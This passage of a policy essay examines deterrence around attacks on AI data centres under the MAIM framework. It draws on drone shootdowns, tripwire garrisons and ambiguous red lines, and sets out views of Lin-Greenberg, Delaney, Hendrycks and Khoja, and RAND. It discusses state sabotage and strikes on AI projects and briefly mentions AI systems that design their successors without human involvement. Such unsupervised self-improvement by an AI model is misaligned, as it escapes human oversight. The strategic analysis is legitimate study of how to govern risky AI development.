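In the survey, support for retaliation fell to about a third when there was no crew, while support for attacking rose by only about a fifth. On those figures, keeping people away reduces the risk of war. But a campus worth tens of billions of dollars is very different from a drone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States would reply with force to 80 per cent of strikes on a staffed campus and 60 per cent of strikes on an empty one. The benefit would then disappear if keeping people away made attacks just a third more likely.

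The two effects are connected because an empty site is more tempting only if the attacker expects restraint. A rival that knew the United States would bomb it whether or not anyone died would have little extra reason to attack an empty campus. The greatest danger is that an attacker expects restraint and is wrong, which nearly happened to Iran in June 2019.

### When the losses mount up

A state might tolerate one non-fatal attack but not ten. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken once losses hamper military operations, which may happen sooner in states with few drones.

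Restraint over drone losses can last a long time, as it did during the Cold War. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, describes how the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft, including drones, outside combat zones. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the drone losses, even after its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals.

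Restraint after a drone attack also doesn't necessarily lead the attacker to target crewed aircraft. In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), Lin-Greenberg pointed out that the mild American response when Iran tried to shoot down a Predator in 2012 had not emboldened Iran to fire at a crewed aircraft. Five months after he said this, Iran shot down the Global Hawk and claimed to have spared the crewed plane beside it. Iran may have learned that drones were fairly safe to attack without concluding that other targets were too.

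The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, shot down an American MQ-9 Reaper drone off the Yemeni coast in November 2023. The United States did not bomb Yemen in response. It began air strikes two months later, after the Houthis had launched more than two dozen attacks on merchant ships and fired at American warships. Biden gave the attacks on shipping as his reason.

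The Houthis kept shooting at Reaper drones, and by early March 2025 they claimed to have destroyed about 15. On 15 March Trump began a much heavier bombing campaign. He accused the Houthis of attacking American ships, aircraft and drones, but most of his complaint was about shipping, and the Houthis had threatened only days earlier to resume attacks on Israeli vessels. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that repeated drone losses make a government less restrained.

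The drone losses seem to have hampered American operations most once the campaign was under way. The Houthis shot down seven Reapers, worth about $200 million, between the end of March and late April, and American officials said this was making it harder to find targets. On 6 May Trump announced a truce under which the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. The mounting losses may have given him a reason to stop fighting rather than escalate, because such losses make a campaign harder and more expensive to continue, even as they add to a government's grievance.

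The United States had a few hundred Reapers when the Houthis began shooting them down, but it has far fewer leading AI campuses. If Lin-Greenberg is right, the United States would retaliate much sooner for attacks on campuses, perhaps after the second or third. A rival whose first strike drew no retaliation could easily misjudge the response to its next one.

### People as a tripwire

A government could instead keep people at a site precisely because an attack would kill them. Schelling described this logic in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the American garrison in West Berlin as his example. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to stay out of the war.

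Stationing soldiers at an AI campus as a tripwire makes most sense where an attacker might doubt that the government cares enough to fight. Few attackers would doubt that the United States cares about Texas, so soldiers at a Texan campus would add little. They could matter more at an American-owned campus in the Persian Gulf, where the host country and the United States might each leave the response to the other. With American soldiers there, it would be much clearer that an attack could kill Americans and that the United States would have to respond.

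But tripwires may not work even abroad. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small deployments do not deter aggression, because a small force can't prevent an attacker from taking what it wants before help arrives, and the deaths of a few soldiers may not compel their government to join the war. They think a deployment has to be large enough to change the local balance of forces to deter an attack.

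The first argument against tripwires concerns the seizure of territory, which a state trying to stop an AI project doesn't need. A similar point applies, though, because soldiers guarding a data centre could not stop a missile. Only air defences would change the attacker's chance of destroying it. The second argument applies directly, because a government that relies on a tripwire could lose its people and still not strike back. The United States did not retaliate after North Korea killed 31 of its servicemen in 1969 or after Iraq killed 37 of its sailors in 1987.

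Under MAIM's logic, an attacker that believes a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival probably won't call off a strike because 50 soldiers are in the building. Using soldiers as a tripwire works better against a state with less at stake, such as one that wants to frighten investors.

Using people as tripwires also raises legal problems. The law of armed conflict forbids using civilians to shield military targets, so a state may not keep technicians in a militarily important data centre during a war to deter an attack. Soldiers are lawful targets themselves, and their presence would make it easier for an attacker to argue that the site was military.

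Promising severe retaliation regardless of the death toll avoids these problems, since nobody has to be in the building. Delaney thinks China would be especially afraid of escalation if the United States had publicly committed to a strong response. But the promise is hard to make believable, because a president would have to bomb a nuclear power over a building in which no one had died, and the rival would know how unattractive that choice was. If the rival attacked anyway, the president would have to carry out the threat or show that American promises about AI facilities meant little.

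### Saying where the line is

Pompeo told Iran in 2019 that one American death would bring a counterattack. A rival given such a precise warning knows what to avoid, but may also conclude that anything short of a death is fairly safe. An attacker could cut an AI campus's fibre-optic cables, then damage its grid connection, and finally destroy an evacuated building, all without crossing the announced line.

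Delaney points out that no clear line marks when an American AI project would become dangerous enough for China to attack. The United States could therefore expand its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of them large enough to prompt China to act. He calls this "salami-slicing". But he argues that ambiguity can still deter. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew it would go unpunished.

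Hendrycks and Khoja also defend ambiguity. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never defined exactly which attacks would bring which response. They add that much of the law relies on loose terms such as "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile.

The power grid is a doubtful example, because rivals may have left it alone for other reasons. Ambiguity also works only while attackers believe the government might respond. If a state never responded to non-fatal attacks, its rivals would soon learn where its threshold was, whatever its official policy.

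A government could compromise by warning that it may retaliate even if an attack kills nobody, without saying how. This would discourage the most dangerous mistake, which is attacking in the false belief that the victim won't retaliate unless people die. It would also leave a president free to choose sanctions. But a rival might dismiss a warning with no stated consequence.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states discuss the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder in advance, so that the victim of an attack doesn't mistake it for something worse. A government that knew a rival wanted to destroy only one training project would have less reason to fear a general war. These discussions wouldn't have to reveal how the victim would respond, so they could reduce the risk of misunderstanding without signaling that a strike would draw little retaliation.

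### What divides MAIM's critics and defenders

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A state loses its AI project whether it halts the project or carries on until someone destroys it, so if the losses are about the same, it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that an attack would not do enough harm to deter a rival set on winning.

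Besides destroying a state's AI project, an attack could kill people, endanger a city or start a war. Building AI facilities in remote places reduces these further dangers, which makes a rival more willing to carry out a threat to attack. But it also gives the threatened state less to fear, so the threat is a weaker deterrent if Rehman and colleagues are right.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Rivals could also push it towards safer methods by aiming their threats at the riskiest ones, above all AI systems that design their successors without human involvement. If the state continued despite milder sabotage and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more severe.

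Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Keeping people away from AI facilities could add to this danger, because a government needs less certainty to order an attack it expects to kill nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race for superintelligence creates the same risk, and that inspections would reduce it. Their answer is strongest if states agree to inspections before a crisis. Without inspections, a rival might destroy a remote campus that was only serving ordinary customers.

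The speed of AI progress may also affect how an attacker acts and whether it gives warning. Abecassis argues that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, before rivals have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If an attacker had months, it could try sabotage first, then threaten a strike and give people time to leave. If it had only days, it would be more likely to use whatever weapon was ready, and it might not warn anyone for fear that the developers would copy the model and move it elsewhere.

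People who agreed on all these probabilities could still disagree about where to put data centres, because they might rank the outcomes differently. Delaney compares a nuclear war between the United States and China, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Someone who thinks developers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes on data centres to get one, and would want those strikes to kill as few people as possible. Someone more worried about nuclear war would not want any strike to look low-risk. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification, which governments would need in order to enforce an agreement to pause.
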